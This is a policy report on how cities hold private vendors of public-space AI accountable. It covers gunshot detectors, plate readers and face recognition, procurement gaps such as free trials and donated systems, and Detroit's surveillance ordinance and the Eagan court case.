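# Accountability for Privately Operated AI in Municipal Public Spaces

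## The systems, the parties and what it means to answer for them

Many cities rely on artificial intelligence run by companies and nonprofits. These organizations supply software-driven equipment for streets, parks and transit, mostly for police use, and often keep operating it after installing it. The common kinds are gunshot detectors, license plate readers, security robots and live face recognition. Accountability for these systems concerns who must explain what they do, to whom, and what happens if the explanation is inadequate.

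A vendor is the private company or nonprofit that supplies or runs such a system. Governments get most of their AI from vendors. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) cites a 2023 statement by US Senator Gary Peters that federal agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. Experts say the share is even higher in state and local governments, which have fewer staff who could build such tools.

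### How the systems work

Gunshot detection systems use street microphones and software to locate suspected gunfire and report it to police. The best-known is ShotSpotter, which was under contract in 178 cities at the end of 2025. Its maker, SoundThinking, typically installs 15 to 25 sensors per square mile, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Each sensor filters out traffic and wind noise. When it detects a sudden bang, it sends the company's servers the time and angle of the sound's arrival and a few other measurements, such as its sharpness and how fast it faded. Software then calculates the location from the differences in arrival time between sensors. At least three sensors must detect the same bang because the calculation has three unknowns: two map coordinates and the time of the shot. Next, a classifier, a program trained on past recordings to tell gunfire from other noises,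 discards sounds that are clearly not gunfire. Company staff listen to the rest and decide whether to send an alert, usually within about 45 seconds of the shot.

The vendor does all of that, and the city becomes involved only at the end. In New York, the alert enters the police department's own computer system, which routes it to the right precinct and to officers' phones, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024). The police may then send someone to look.

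A license plate reader is a camera that photographs each passing vehicle and makes its plate, time, place and appearance searchable. A lawsuit in Boulder, Colorado, has produced a good public description of the readers supplied there by the vendor Flock. The Boulder County District Court's *Order Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, as a court must at that stage, but no judge has yet tested them. According to those allegations, Flock's cameras photograph everything that passes, including bicycles. Its software builds a profile of each vehicle, from make and color to bumper stickers and roof racks, and its cloud platform keeps the images for 30 days. A police officer can log in, search by plate number or plain-English description, and map where the vehicle has been. Plate readers can also alert police when they detect a plate on a watchlist,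 which is the set of plates or faces for which a system raises an alert.

A security robot patrols a route or stands in one place, collects data with cameras and other sensors, and sends the data to people who monitor it. The American maker Knightscope offers its robots by subscription. edgar.tools' *Knightscope, Inc*, a summary of the company's March 2025 securities filing, also lists cloud software, network operations and a human monitoring service. So the vendor can supply the robot, keep it running and employ the person who watches the video, while the client decides where it should patrol and whether to respond. The vendor may come to handle the response too. In March 2026 Knightscope told investors that, after buying a firm called Event Risk, it could sell "machines, software, and humans" as one package.

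Live face recognition compares people's faces with a watchlist as they walk past a camera. The software finds each face in the video, turns it into a list of numbers, and measures how close that list is to the one for each face on the watchlist. If a match is close enough to pass a set threshold, the software alerts an operator, and an officer decides whether to stop the person. A lower threshold catches more people on the watchlist but also flags more people who aren't on it. If 20,000 people walk past in a day and the system wrongly matches one in 1,000, police get 20 false alerts. If it wrongly matches one in 10,000, they get two. The vendor builds the software and normally supplies a default threshold. Who compiles the watchlist and who monitors the alerts vary from place to place.

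### Three arrangements

Cities can use the same camera under quite different contractual arrangements. In the first, the city runs a vendor's tool. Boulder's license plate readers roughly fit this arrangement because police officers do the searching, and the city's contract allows them to search only for evidence in criminal investigations. The images stay on Flock's platform.

The second is a vendor-operated service, in which the vendor owns the equipment, runs the software and sells the city the results. A clear example is the City of Sacramento's *Agreement* (2025) for ShotSpotter, which went before the city council that September at a price of up to $2.65 million through June 2030. Sacramento gets a license to use the alerts. SoundThinking, the vendor, chooses where the sensors go, gets permission from the property owners, maintains the sensors, hosts the system, reviews the sounds and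 may update the software at its sole discretion.

In the third arrangement, a private organization runs its own network and police receive the output without a contract, as New Orleans officers did with face recognition alerts from the nonprofit camera network Project NOLA.

In practice, cities mix these arrangements. Boulder's police have 31 Flock cameras of their own and can also search cameras belonging to the university's police and private businesses, for a total of more than 40.

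| | City runs a vendor's tool | Vendor-operated service | Private network, no contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the equipment | City or vendor, depending on the deal | Vendor | The network or the property owners who host its cameras |
| Who holds the data | Often the vendor, on its cloud; city staff search it | Vendor; the city has a license to use the results | The network |
| Who sets the alert threshold | Vendor supplies a default, which the city may be able to change | Vendor, through its software and its reviewers | The network |
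| Who decides what to do | City | City, once the vendor has chosen to send an alert | Police, once the network has chosen to tell them |

Police make the last decision in every column, but in the second and third they decide only on what reaches them, which excludes any sound or face the operator dismissed.

### Accountability as a relationship

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than common usage, which applies the word to almost anything good about government, and it can be checked against a particular case. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but nothing in the definition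 limits it to the EU.

Under this definition, a vendor that posts a transparency page has informed the public, but it has not yet accounted for anything if no particular person or body can question it. A public hearing before a purchase doesn't count either, strictly speaking, because accounting comes after the fact, though Bovens allows that officials who expect questions later often behave better beforehand. The actor must also face possible consequences, but these need not be fines. Bad publicity or a lost contract can be enough.

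A city has several such forums, with different powers. The council can question a police chief in public and refuse to pay for a renewal. An auditor can examine the records but, as Bovens observes, usually has to leave enforcement to politicians. For example, when the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected chief financial officer, audited how police managed ShotSpotter, the police agreed with two of the five recommendations, rejected one and took no clear position on the other two. A court can order a change or award damages, but only for someone with a legal claim. Anyone can use a public records law to request a government body's documents and data, and a journalist who does so can embarrass a department but cannot compel it to act. Voters can remove the mayor and the council, but only every few years, and they rarely vote on surveillance alone.

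### What changes when the operator is private

These forums grew up around public officials, and a vendor in the middle weakens each part of the relationship.

The first question is who the actor is. If officers hurry to a block expecting a gunman and find teenagers with firecrackers, the sensors, the classifier, the company's reviewer, the dispatcher and the officers all played a part in the response. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which outsiders cannot work out who contributed what. Hickok (2022) argues in *Public procurement of artificial intelligence systems* that AI makes the problem worse because different parties may collect the data, build the model and maintain it, and because with some techniques even the developers cannot say how the system reached a given result.

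The duty to explain is also narrower when a vendor runs the system. A police department answers to the council because the law puts it under the council or the mayor, whereas a vendor's duty comes mainly from its contract and is owed to whoever signed it. No third party can enforce the terms of Sacramento's agreement with SoundThinking, so a resident living next to a microphone has no claim on the company under it. The alert data also count as SoundThinking's confidential information.

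A city may also lack information about the systems it uses. New York's police told the comptroller's auditors that SoundThinking does not tell them the exact location of its sensors. The company has a respectable reason, since the Policing Project at New York University's law school, which reviewed the system's privacy risks at the company's request, recommended against sharing the locations. Still, a department that does not know where the microphones are will have trouble checking the coverage it pays for. In Boulder, a commuter named William Freeman asked the police for Flock's pictures of his car. A records supervisor replied that the city did not possess them and would have to search Flock's system to find any. Freeman has sued over that answer, and in November 2026 Boulder County District Court let the claim proceed.

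Consequences are also harder to impose on private operators. Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive. A person whose constitutional rights were violated can generally sue a private operator on that ground only if a court treats the operator as a state actor, meaning that its conduct legally counts as the government's own. Accountability is weakest when a private network has no contract with the city, because the city has no enforceable right to an explanation and the police can truthfully say that the system is not theirs.

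### Whether buying a system makes policy

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argues that a government buying a machine learning system is often setting policy without noticing. The system's designers must choose what it should optimize, which data it should learn from, how confident it must be before it flags something, and whether a false alarm is worse than a miss. Officials or front-line staff used to settle such questions by judgment. If a federal agency settled them by regulation, the law would generally require it to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. Purchasing rules, however, mostly concern price and fair competition. Federal law exempts contracts from notice and comment, and as a rule only a disappointed bidder has standing to challenge an award. The vendor therefore makes the choices, and no one has to defend them in public.

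Mulligan and Bamberger's leading example is COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Wisconsin judges used it in sentencing, and a defendant challenged it up to the state supreme court, but the courts could never establish how the program took gender into account. Mulligan and Bamberger also draw on a study by the legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sought records on six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, could provide both the algorithm and a real account of its development.

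None of this evidence comes from public spaces, and the procedural law in it is largely federal, whereas cities buy under state and local rules, but the core of the argument still applies. In 2021 New York's police added a service-level agreement to the ShotSpotter contract, which sets a performance target and a penalty for missing it. The company has to detect at least 90% of outdoor, unsilenced gunfire in the covered areas and locate it to within 25 meters. The comptroller's auditors pointed out that the formula penalizes missed shootings but doesn't count false alerts, so a vendor does better to send a doubtful alert than to withhold it. That may well be the right choice, given how serious a missed shooting can be. But the police and the company were also making a decision, in a contract renewal, about how often armed officers turn up in particular neighborhoods for no reason.

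Mulligan and Bamberger want governments to handle such purchases more like rulemaking, with technical experts, impact assessments and public comment. They also propose "contestable design", in which systems expose the value choices built into them and let people intervene over time.

A skeptic can answer that contracts already let cities hold suppliers to account, and that they pass Bovens's test rather well. In New York, SoundThinking owes a credit worth two weeks of a borough's fees if it misses the target there in at least two months of a quarter, and the auditors concluded that the police had generally supervised the vendor properly. Sacramento's terms let either side leave on 30 days' notice, with a refund of unused fees. They also include an indemnity, under which the company must pay the city's losses if someone sues the city over certain kinds of company misconduct. The threat of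 leaving also has force, since SoundThinking lost roughly $9 million in annual revenue when Chicago did not renew in 2024. The company took in $104.1 million the following year. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025), which draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, describes purchasing as one of the few levers that governments have while no federal regulation binds AI vendors.

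This answer seems right about the vendor but much weaker about the buyer. A contract holds the company to what the police department requested, and Mulligan and Bamberger complain that no outsider questioned the request. Competition does not always help either. Sacramento's staff asked the council to suspend competitive bidding because, they said, only one other company offered a similar system and it would not meet the city's needs. Without bidding, there is no losing bidder to object. Leaving a contract may also be harder than a 30-day clause suggests. SoundThinking told its shareholders that physical deployment creates "switching friction", because sensors become part of how a department operates and customers do not drop them as readily as ordinary software.

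A city cannot rely on a contract where none exists, and ordinary purchasing controls can fail when a system is free. In 2018 the public learned that New Orleans police had been using predictive policing software, donated by the data company Palantir, to decide where to send officers. Johnson and colleagues recount that because no money changed hands, the deal never triggered the usual requirement of council debate and approval, and key officials and council members did not know it existed.

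## Finding out what is running and how it was bought

A council, auditor or court can't question a system that nobody knows exists. The first task is therefore to list the AI systems operating in a city's public spaces and trace how each one came to be there. That history determines which officials looked at the system, whether anyone negotiated the terms, and what paperwork exists.

City employees cannot always say which AI systems their city has bought. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes an employee who believed their city had never bought anything related to AI, although coworkers said it had.

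### A full competitive purchase

The same study, the fuller account of the interviews with 19 city employees mentioned above, sets out six steps in a full purchase:

1. Planning: a city employee identifies a use for an AI system.
2. Solicitation: the city invites competing offers, often through a request for proposals, a document that describes what it needs and asks vendors how they would provide it.
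3. Review and award: staff score the offers and choose a winner. In one city, ten employees scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project team's qualifications, then met to pick three finalists for a live demonstration.
4. Contract negotiation: the city and the vendor agree on the price, the length of the deal and each side's obligations.
5. Legislation: the council votes on the contract. Only some cities have this step.
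6. Deployment: the city starts using the system.

A purchase that goes through all six leaves a request, score sheets, a contract and a council vote that someone can find later. It also involves lawyers, purchasing staff and IT specialists who don't work for the department that wants the system. They may still miss a lot. The IT reviewers in the study mostly checked security, ease of use and compatibility with existing software. They rarely asked whether the product worked, because buyers of ordinary software tend to assume that it does.

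### Routes that skip steps

City rules let employees spend up to a set amount at their own discretion, typically with a government-issued purchasing card. A procurement director told the researchers that these thresholds use price to sort purchases by risk. Price is a poor measure of risk for surveillance tools, because a cheap login can give access to an enormous database. A purchase under the threshold usually involves no competition, scoring, negotiation or council vote, and in some cities the IT department never learns of it.

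In a piggyback purchase, a city buys under a contract that another government has already negotiated. The city does not solicit or score bids itself, and relies on a vendor comparison made for the other government's needs. It often accepts that government's terms unchanged, which leaves out any AI clauses the city's own lawyers have drafted. A council that votes on every contract will still see the purchase.

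A pilot is a limited trial of a system in real use, often cheap or free. A free pilot falls under any cost threshold, so it can avoid every review between planning and deployment. It can also change the later debate, because the department already has users who want to keep the product when it asks for money. For example, BuzzFeed News reported in February 2020 that police in Senoia, Georgia, bought a license for the face recognition service Clearview AI after a free trial.

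A city may receive a system as a donation, either from the vendor or from a third party that pays for it, such as a police foundation, a nonprofit that raises private money for a police department. Palantir supplied the Los Angeles police through such a foundation, according to Type Investigations (2018). Gifts can bypass bidding and the council, and the city's accounts may show no payment to the vendor.

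A system can also change after a city has bought it properly. Vendors add AI features to products already under contract, sometimes without telling city staff. Because the city isn't buying anything new, there is no purchase to prompt a review.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that full competitive purchases of AI are infrequent, although 19 interviews are not enough to estimate how infrequent. Many of their examples are office tools such as ChatGPT. Street equipment costs more and needs installing, so it is probably bought through a formal process more often than a chatbot is.

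### What city staff could see

The researchers interviewed 19 city employees between December 2023 and June 2024, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They checked the employees' answers against the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. All seven cities used AI from vendors, and five could not build their own. The systems discussed included license plate readers and gunshot detection.

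The interviewees responsible for overseeing AI often did not know what AI their colleagues were using. An IT director in a large city, whom the study calls Adrian, said the city had few ways to control or even see departments' purchases below a five-figure sum. The city had long given the police and the schools wide autonomy, and neither had to consult IT before buying technology.

When a purchase fell under the threshold, nobody negotiated, and the city accepted the vendor's terms as written. Negotiation did not always help. One IT manager said that companies "are willing to walk away from a contract" because they can easily sell to another city. Once a system's harms became apparent, three employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city had trouble reaching its vendor and found that its contract allowed only five support calls.

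The sample has clear limits. The researchers recruited through their own professional contacts and asked those people to introduce others. Seven of the eight cities they invited agreed to take part, and ten of the 19 employees interviewed worked in cities of more than 500,000 people. The researchers interviewed no vendors or residents, and none of the employees worked in a police department. The remarks about police autonomy therefore come from IT and purchasing staff, who may disapprove of departments that bypass them. Their accounts of missing visibility are more reliable because they concern what these staff could see themselves.

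### Palantir's gift to New Orleans

The journalist Ali Winston uncovered Palantir's work in New Orleans in a February 2018 investigation for The Verge, which Type Investigations also published. Winston mainly describes a tool for picking out people, although later summaries describe software that decided where to send officers. The tool linked people through social media and police files, such as records of street encounters and jail phone calls. The city used it to list about 3,900 people whose connections put them at high risk of involvement in gun violence.

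New Orleans Mayor Mitch Landrieu signed the agreement with Palantir on February 23, 2012. James Carville, a political consultant and paid adviser to Palantir, had brought the two sides together, and they later extended the deal three times. Comparable licenses and support can cost millions of dollars a year. Palantir gained free access to city data for training its software and a success story to use in selling it. The company offered Chicago's police a package that drew on the New Orleans work, priced at about $3 million, but they never bought it.

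The council president and the chair of the council's criminal justice committee learned of the arrangement from the reporter. Two University of Cincinnati professors had evaluated the city's violence-reduction strategy and helped design a gang database that fed the software, without knowing the software existed. In one gang prosecution the government handed over more than 60,000 pages of evidence, none of which mentioned Palantir, according to a source familiar with the trial.

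Johnson and colleagues blame the missing checks on the lack of payment, and Winston's reporting points to a second cause. New Orleans has a "strong mayor" government, in which the council does not approve police contracts, so a paid deal might have escaped a vote too. Payment would still have helped, because council members would probably have asked about an item in the budget. To prevent a repeat, a city would have to address both the gift rule and the council's lack of authority.

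Although the project was largely secret, Carville praised it on a California radio station in 2014, and Palantir mentioned it in its philanthropy report the next year. A search of Palantir's publicity would have revealed the company's relationship with the city, but not the predictions about individuals. Two weeks after Winston's article, the mayor's office said it would not renew the agreement.

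### Clearview's free trials

Clearview AI marketed its software directly to individual officers. The software compares an uploaded photo with billions of images copied from websites, so an officer with a login can use it without a city camera. Until early 2020 the company offered free trials, usually for 30 days, to almost anyone with a government or police email address, and officers could sign up without a superior's approval.

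In February 2020 BuzzFeed News analyzed leaked logs from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The logs showed nearly 500,000 searches by users at 2,228 public agencies, companies and other institutions in 27 countries. Most of these organizations were on free trials. More than 30 New York police officers had accounts and had run over 11,000 searches. The department had no contract with Clearview and said that its practices neither authorized such services nor specifically prohibited them.

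A follow-up by BuzzFeed News in April 2021 focused on American public agencies. The data listed more than 7,000 people at 1,803 agencies, who had run almost 340,000 searches by February 2020. Reporters contacted every agency; 337 confirmed that employees had used or tested the software, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not answer. Officials at 34 agencies said they had found employees using it without approval. More troubling, 69 agencies first denied any use, then looked again and found some. A police captain in Chula Vista, California, insisted that officers could not sign up on their own, then discovered that several had. In Tacoma, Washington, one officer ran nearly 800 searches during a year-long trial.

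The data came from an anonymous source. Clearview's lawyer said in 2020 that it contained many inaccuracies, and a year later the company would neither confirm nor dispute its authenticity. Some searches were demonstrations or officers looking up colleagues, so the totals show how widely the software spread rather than how often police used it in investigations. The 69 reversals are stronger evidence because the agencies themselves admitted them, and they suggest that a department's denial is unreliable unless it has asked its own officers.

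Clearview began requiring a superior's approval for trials after March 2020, along with an administrator to monitor use.

### A search from outside

A journalist or resident can draw on six kinds of evidence, each of which has blind spots.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Council agendas and minutes | Contracts, renewals and the staff's reasons for them | Purchases under the threshold, gifts, and contracts that need no vote |
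| Payment records | Vendor names, amounts and dates | Free trials, gifts, payments by a foundation, and sales through another company |
| Grant files | The technology a department promised to buy, and who paid | Systems that the city funded itself or received free |
| Technology inventories | Systems that city staff have identified, and their purpose | Tools nobody reported, features added later, and private networks |
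| Impact reports | Purpose, cost, data use and effect on civil liberties | Undeclared systems, and most systems in cities without a surveillance ordinance |
| A survey of the street | Visible cameras and robots, and their locations | Hidden sensors, software behind an ordinary camera, and who receives the data |

Payment records are a good place to start because they identify vendors and the agencies that paid them. A search of the spending database GovSpend showed that the New York State Police had paid $15,000 for Clearview licenses and that Wyomissing, a small town in Pennsylvania, had paid $1,000. Spending data could not have shown the New York City officers' Clearview searches, which were free. Officials may also withhold a contract, as when New York's comptroller, citing security, did not disclose the city police's contract with Palantir.

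A researcher who knows a vendor's name can search for it in the council's agendas, the police foundation's annual reports and the vendor's press releases. Grant applications are useful because a department has to describe what it will do with the money, sometimes well before it buys anything. Impact reports, which surveillance ordinances require before a department acquires surveillance technology, give the most detail where they exist. A formal ban does not prove that use has stopped. BuzzFeed's reporters found that police in Alameda, California, kept using Clearview after the council banned face recognition in December 2019.

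For the street survey, the researcher should photograph each device and note its location, the direction it faces and any maker's label, then compare the results with the contracts. Devices that match no contract deserve the most attention. They may belong to a business or a university whose cameras the police can search, as in Boulder. Gunshot sensors are much harder to find, and even New York's police don't know exactly where theirs are.

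The last step is to put the findings to the department in writing. A department asked "Do you use face recognition?" can answer as Chula Vista did. It is better to ask whether any employee has had an account, paid or free, with a named vendor, and how the department checked. A public records request for emails to and from the vendor can then test the answer. BuzzFeed News filed more than 140 requests and obtained Clearview's sales messages to police and correspondence with individual officers.

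### A search from inside

City staff can see records that outsiders cannot, but they face shadow IT, technology that employees use without approval. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025) advises cities to set up a way to catch new systems first, then work backward through the old ones. Otherwise a city's inventory of AI systems starts going out of date at once.

To catch new systems, one city added a checkbox to its purchasing software that sends any request involving AI to trained reviewers. Another requires employees to submit a ticket before using any AI tool for work, even a free one, and keeps a list of approved tools that need no further review. Contracts can require vendors to report new AI features.

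For older systems, staff can go through past contracts and card purchases and ask employees what they use. One city ran its survey anonymously so that people would not fear punishment. Anonymity probably produces more honest answers, but the city can't ask respondents about a particular tool afterward, and an officer with an unauthorized account may still not reply. The vendor may have better records. Clearview recorded each organization's log-ins, searches and most recent search, so a city can ask a vendor for every account registered to city email addresses. It can also check its network for visits to the vendor's website.

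Each entry in the inventory should state who owns the equipment, who holds the data, how the system came to be installed and which reviews it did not go through. The definition of AI also matters, because a department that thinks of its license plate readers as cameras may leave them out.

### One review for everything

Some cities try to close all of these routes by having one office review every vendor relationship. In one large city in the interview study, anything involving a company goes through a central purchasing review. This includes gifts, which staff say still need a defined scope of work and a contract. According to Eslami and colleagues, Tempe, Arizona, adopted a policy in June 2023 that requires every department to review each AI acquisition with IT. San José, California, requires a review of any algorithm-based system, and its chief privacy officer runs the risk analysis. In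 Adrian's city, by contrast, the police could buy technology without telling IT.

A central review would probably have caught the Palantir agreement if the mayor's office had followed the rule. It would have been less effective at catching the use of Clearview, because an officer who signs up by email doesn't file a request. Most of the cities with privacy staff had two to five people to review every technology purchase, so some cities sort systems by risk and approve the minor ones quickly. Reviewers may also lack the power to refuse a purchase. One privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her office could not force a department to abandon one, despite the risks.

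The study does not count the systems that either kind of city missed, so the case for central review rests mostly on what employees said about it. The case still seems strong, since a reviewer can't question a purchase that never reaches them. But the review takes place inside city hall, and a privacy officer's approval gives residents no say. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes buying AI for public space as a moment of democratic authorization as well as an administrative process.

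## Getting public approval before the purchase

A surveillance ordinance gives residents a say by requiring public notice and a city council vote before a city department acquires surveillance technology. The ACLU of Wisconsin counts 26 jurisdictions with such a law. An earlier count by the national ACLU found 24, covering more than 18 million people. Others may follow. Austin's council ordered a draft ordinance early in 2026 after a dispute over a parks security contract, according to *The Regulatory Shift in Municipal Surveillance*, a review of local policy by the consultancy Stateside Associates.

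Under most of these laws, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, the department writes an impact report and elected officials vote on the purchase. In many places, the department also reports back every year. The laws differ considerably in what happens when a city skips a step. Detroit is a useful example because its police skipped one and an appeals court has ruled on it.

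### Detroit's ordinance, step by step

The City of Detroit's *Ordinance No. 2021-17* (2021) covers electronic devices and software that can collect or analyze information about an identifiable person or group. It lists 17 kinds, including license plate readers, gunshot detection and face recognition. It exempts police body cameras, in-vehicle cameras and security cameras on most city buildings. It also applies to acquisitions made without payment, so a gift like Palantir's to New Orleans would need a vote in Detroit.

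Before the council can consider a system, the department must write an impact report with 14 parts. These include where the system will go, what it will cost, how it could harm civil rights, which uses are prohibited, how long the data will be kept, who else will receive the data and who will oversee the system. The police must write theirs with the Board of Police Commissioners, a civilian oversight body. The department must then post the report on the city's website at least 14 days before any meeting on the purchase. Residents can comment when a council committee considers the purchase, again if the full council does, and at a special hearing if a majority of members wants one.

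To approve the purchase, the council must find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil rights and liberties, and that the system will not be used in a discriminatory way or have a disparate impact on any group. The ordinance provides no method for making these findings. Council member Gabriela Santiago-Romero, who chairs the committee that reviews police technology, complained in 2023 that police promised lower crime without giving her a benchmark for judging that promise.

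Once the council approves a request, any use outside the department's report is unlawful. However, the police can later get the Board of Police Commissioners to permit a different use without going back to the council. Each year departments must report on complaints, misuse, costs and the outside bodies that received data. The council must publish how many requests it approved and rejected.

The ordinance has two notable exceptions. In "exigent circumstances", which it does not define, a department can use an unapproved system for up to 30 days, or longer if the council agrees. If three-quarters of the council lets the police sign a nondisclosure agreement, the ordinance's public disclosure rules no longer apply. Employees who break the rules face discipline, but no clause lets a resident sue.

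The City of Detroit's *CIOGS Surveillance Technology Process Outline* (2025) shows what a completed report looks like. The city's technology department filled it in for a vehicle-mounted camera that photographs streets every five meters to map hydrants, signs and potholes. Residents can learn from it that software blurs faces and license plates, and that staff then delete the original images. But the cost section lists only the funding source and a claim of past savings, without a price. The department also named its own manager and chief technology officer when asked which independent people would oversee the system.

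### Enforcement in other cities

Several of the jurisdictions in the NACDL's report created a private right of action, which lets people sue over violations. Three have a suppression remedy, which lets courts exclude evidence that police obtained in breach of the ordinance. The EFF, a digital rights group, considers a right to sue essential. It also wants councils to review their approvals every year and withdraw them where necessary.

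Berkeley, California, has a separate body that scrutinizes police proposals. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), prepared for one council meeting in March 2026, included a nine-page letter on Flock as a vendor and on the combined effect of the city's surveillance systems. Further letters covered police drones and whether a video-sharing program complied with the ordinance. The council can ignore this advice, but it comes from people who did not write the proposal, whereas Detroit's commissioners help write the police report, which makes it awkward for them to criticize it.

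New York relies more on inspection. Its 2020 law makes police publish their policies on surveillance tools but does not give the council a vote on each purchase. According to Stateside Associates, amendments announced in April 2025 let the city's Department of Investigation request a list of the technologies in use and require regular audits of face recognition. An inspector can find an undeclared system that a council would never hear about, but only after the police have acquired it.

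### Eagan v. City of Detroit

Detroit police first acquired ShotSpotter in 2020 for parts of two precincts. In 2022 they asked the council to extend that contract for $1.5 million and to expand the system into new areas for $7 million. By then the ordinance had been in force for a year, and the police had posted no report.

| Date in 2022 | What happened | Days since the report went online |
|---|---|---|
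| June and July | A council committee has the contracts on its agenda | Not yet online |
| September 12 | The committee discusses them; the council president asks for the report | Not yet online |
| September 14 | The police chief gives the council the report | Not yet online |
| September 20 | The full council discusses both contracts | Not yet online |
| September 27 | The council approves the extension | Not yet online |
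| September 28 | The report appears on the city's website | 0 |
| October 4 | The council discusses the expansion | 6 |
| October 11 | The council approves the expansion | 13 |

The report was posted on September 28, so the earliest meeting that could have complied with the ordinance was on October 12, the day after the council finished.

Five residents and a nonprofit sued that November to invalidate both contracts. BridgeDetroit (2023), a local news site, reported that the city's top lawyer argued the council could approve a contract in "complete disregard" of the ordinance. Judge David Allen rejected the city's claim that residents had no right to sue, but he dismissed the case. He counted the 14 days back from the vote on the expansion instead of from the first meeting, and considered the requirement met.

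In October 2025 the Michigan Court of Appeals reversed the lower court judge on this point, 2–1. Judge Brock Swartzle (2025), in *Eagan v City of Detroit*, wrote for the majority that the police had to post the report before the meetings as well as before the votes. The city had therefore broken its ordinance repeatedly.

The court first had to decide whether the residents had standing, the right to bring the case. Since the ordinance gave them no right to sue, they needed a substantial interest that the city had harmed "in a manner different from the citizenry at large". The majority found that they had one because ShotSpotter covered only some neighborhoods, and several of the residents lived in a precinct that had it.

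Judge Kirsten Frank Kelly, dissenting in *Eagan v City of Detroit* (2025), would have dismissed the case. She compared ShotSpotter to a neighbor who hears a shot and calls the police. She argued that the residents who sued had suffered no special injury, because people from other precincts also pass through the covered streets and everyone in Detroit went without the same notice.

Kelly is right that the microphones affect visitors too, but under her conclusion, the more people a system monitors, the harder it becomes for any of them to object. The majority's test has a milder version of this problem. If Detroit put sensors on every block, no resident could point to the difference that established standing in this case, although someone seeking only a declaration that the city broke the law might still be able to sue. A clause in the ordinance giving residents a right to sue would avoid this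 dispute.

The city relied mainly on an exception for equipment that works much like a "previously approved" version. It argued that it needed no new permission because the council had approved ShotSpotter in 2020. The majority looked at how the ordinance uses "approved" elsewhere and concluded that only approval under the ordinance counts. That ruled out the 2020 vote, because the ordinance took effect in June 2021.

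This ruling matters for other old systems. In 2023 the council bought $64,650 worth of fingerprint scanners without an impact report because police had used similar ones since 2018 (BridgeDetroit, 2023). The city should no longer be able to use that excuse when it renews or expands a system that has never had a full review. Until then, systems already running can stay in use.

The judges rejected the residents' challenge to the quality of the report. The residents' lawyers had argued that it left sections blank and omitted studies that cast doubt on ShotSpotter's effectiveness. The judges replied that the police had given substantive information on every required subject and that the residents had cited no standard in the ordinance for judging whether it was enough. So a department can probably satisfy a court with a brief, favorable report, and the council has to ask any tougher questions.

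### Why the contracts survived

The residents relied on older Michigan cases in which courts had refused to uphold contracts that cities made in breach of competitive bidding rules. The majority hesitated to do the same. The residents had not supplied either contract in full, and the part the judges saw did not conflict with the ordinance. The police had also held meetings with residents throughout the summer of 2022. The majority warned officials against treating such safeguards as "mere technicalities", but said it was "not at all clear" that the violation had any remedy.

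It sent that question back to the trial court, along with the city's arguments that the residents had sued too late and that the case was moot because the city had already carried out the contracts. John Philo, a lawyer for the residents, told BridgeDetroit (2025) that this was a double standard because breaking purchasing rules can nullify a contract, while breaking citizen oversight rules apparently does not. His complaint is fair, but the council is partly to blame because it wrote the ordinance without a remedy.

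The city's lawyer predicted another dismissal, according to the Michigan Chronicle's *Michigan court Detroit broke law with ShotSpotter tool*. The $7 million contract expired on June 30, 2026, apparently without a ruling on a remedy, and a court can do little to undo an expired contract.

The ruling may still have changed how the police behave. Detroit's public list of impact reports, *City CIOGS Spec Reports and Documents*, includes a new ShotSpotter report dated November 4, 2025, less than four weeks after the decision. The next ShotSpotter contract reached a council committee the following May, so residents had about six months to read the report.

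### The 2026 extension

In May 2026, Police Chief Todd Bettison asked for a nine-month extension while his department reviewed bids from several companies, including SoundThinking. He told the council that ShotSpotter had been the only gunshot detection technology available when Detroit started, according to *Detroit may replace its controversial ShotSpotter technology* (Warren, 2026). The new contract could also expand gunshot detection to downtown and southwest Detroit.

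On June 30, the Detroit City Council voted five to four to extend its use of gunshot detection technology through March 2027, at a cost of about $2.1 million. All three members of the council committee had recommended refusing the extension. *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to extend gunshot detection tech* (Dailey, 2026) describes a hearing with around two hours of public comment, even after the council had cut each speaker's time by more than half. Council President James Tate, previously a supporter, voted no because the company would not renegotiate the price. Another member, who had opposed the 2022 expansion, voted yes.

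The council seriously debated the renewal, but the timing favored approval. The old contract expired on the day of the vote, so rejecting the renewal would have shut the system off before the city had chosen a replacement. In May, council member Mary Waters had asked the council's research staff for a list of wrongful arrests and lawsuits involving ShotSpotter, but she still had no answer the day before the vote. To have a real choice, a council should require renewal requests several months before a contract ends and postpone the vote if the information it requested hasn't arrived.

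### Notice, consultation, a vote and consent

Cities often call all public involvement "community input", which hides important differences. Notice means telling people in advance what the city plans to do. Consultation means asking for their views, which officials may then ignore. In a representative vote, elected members decide for everyone, including those who objected. Consent requires that a person can refuse and have the refusal respected.

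Detroit's ordinance provides for the first three. In 2022 the police consulted residents all summer but withheld the official notice until after the first vote, so residents commented without having seen the report on the system. Notice can also fail even when the report is online. When police sought a $5 million contract for license plate readers in 2023, they explained in their report that the cameras could not be used for traffic enforcement. Yet nearly every resident who spoke in favor wanted the cameras to reduce speeding, according to BridgeDetroit.

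Unlike a hearing, a council vote can block the purchase. But it gives no special weight to the people who live under the sensors, and members from quieter neighborhoods may outvote their representatives. Teenagers on those blocks and commuters from the suburbs can't vote for council members. During the 2026 debate, one member questioned how many of ShotSpotter's critics lived in Detroit.

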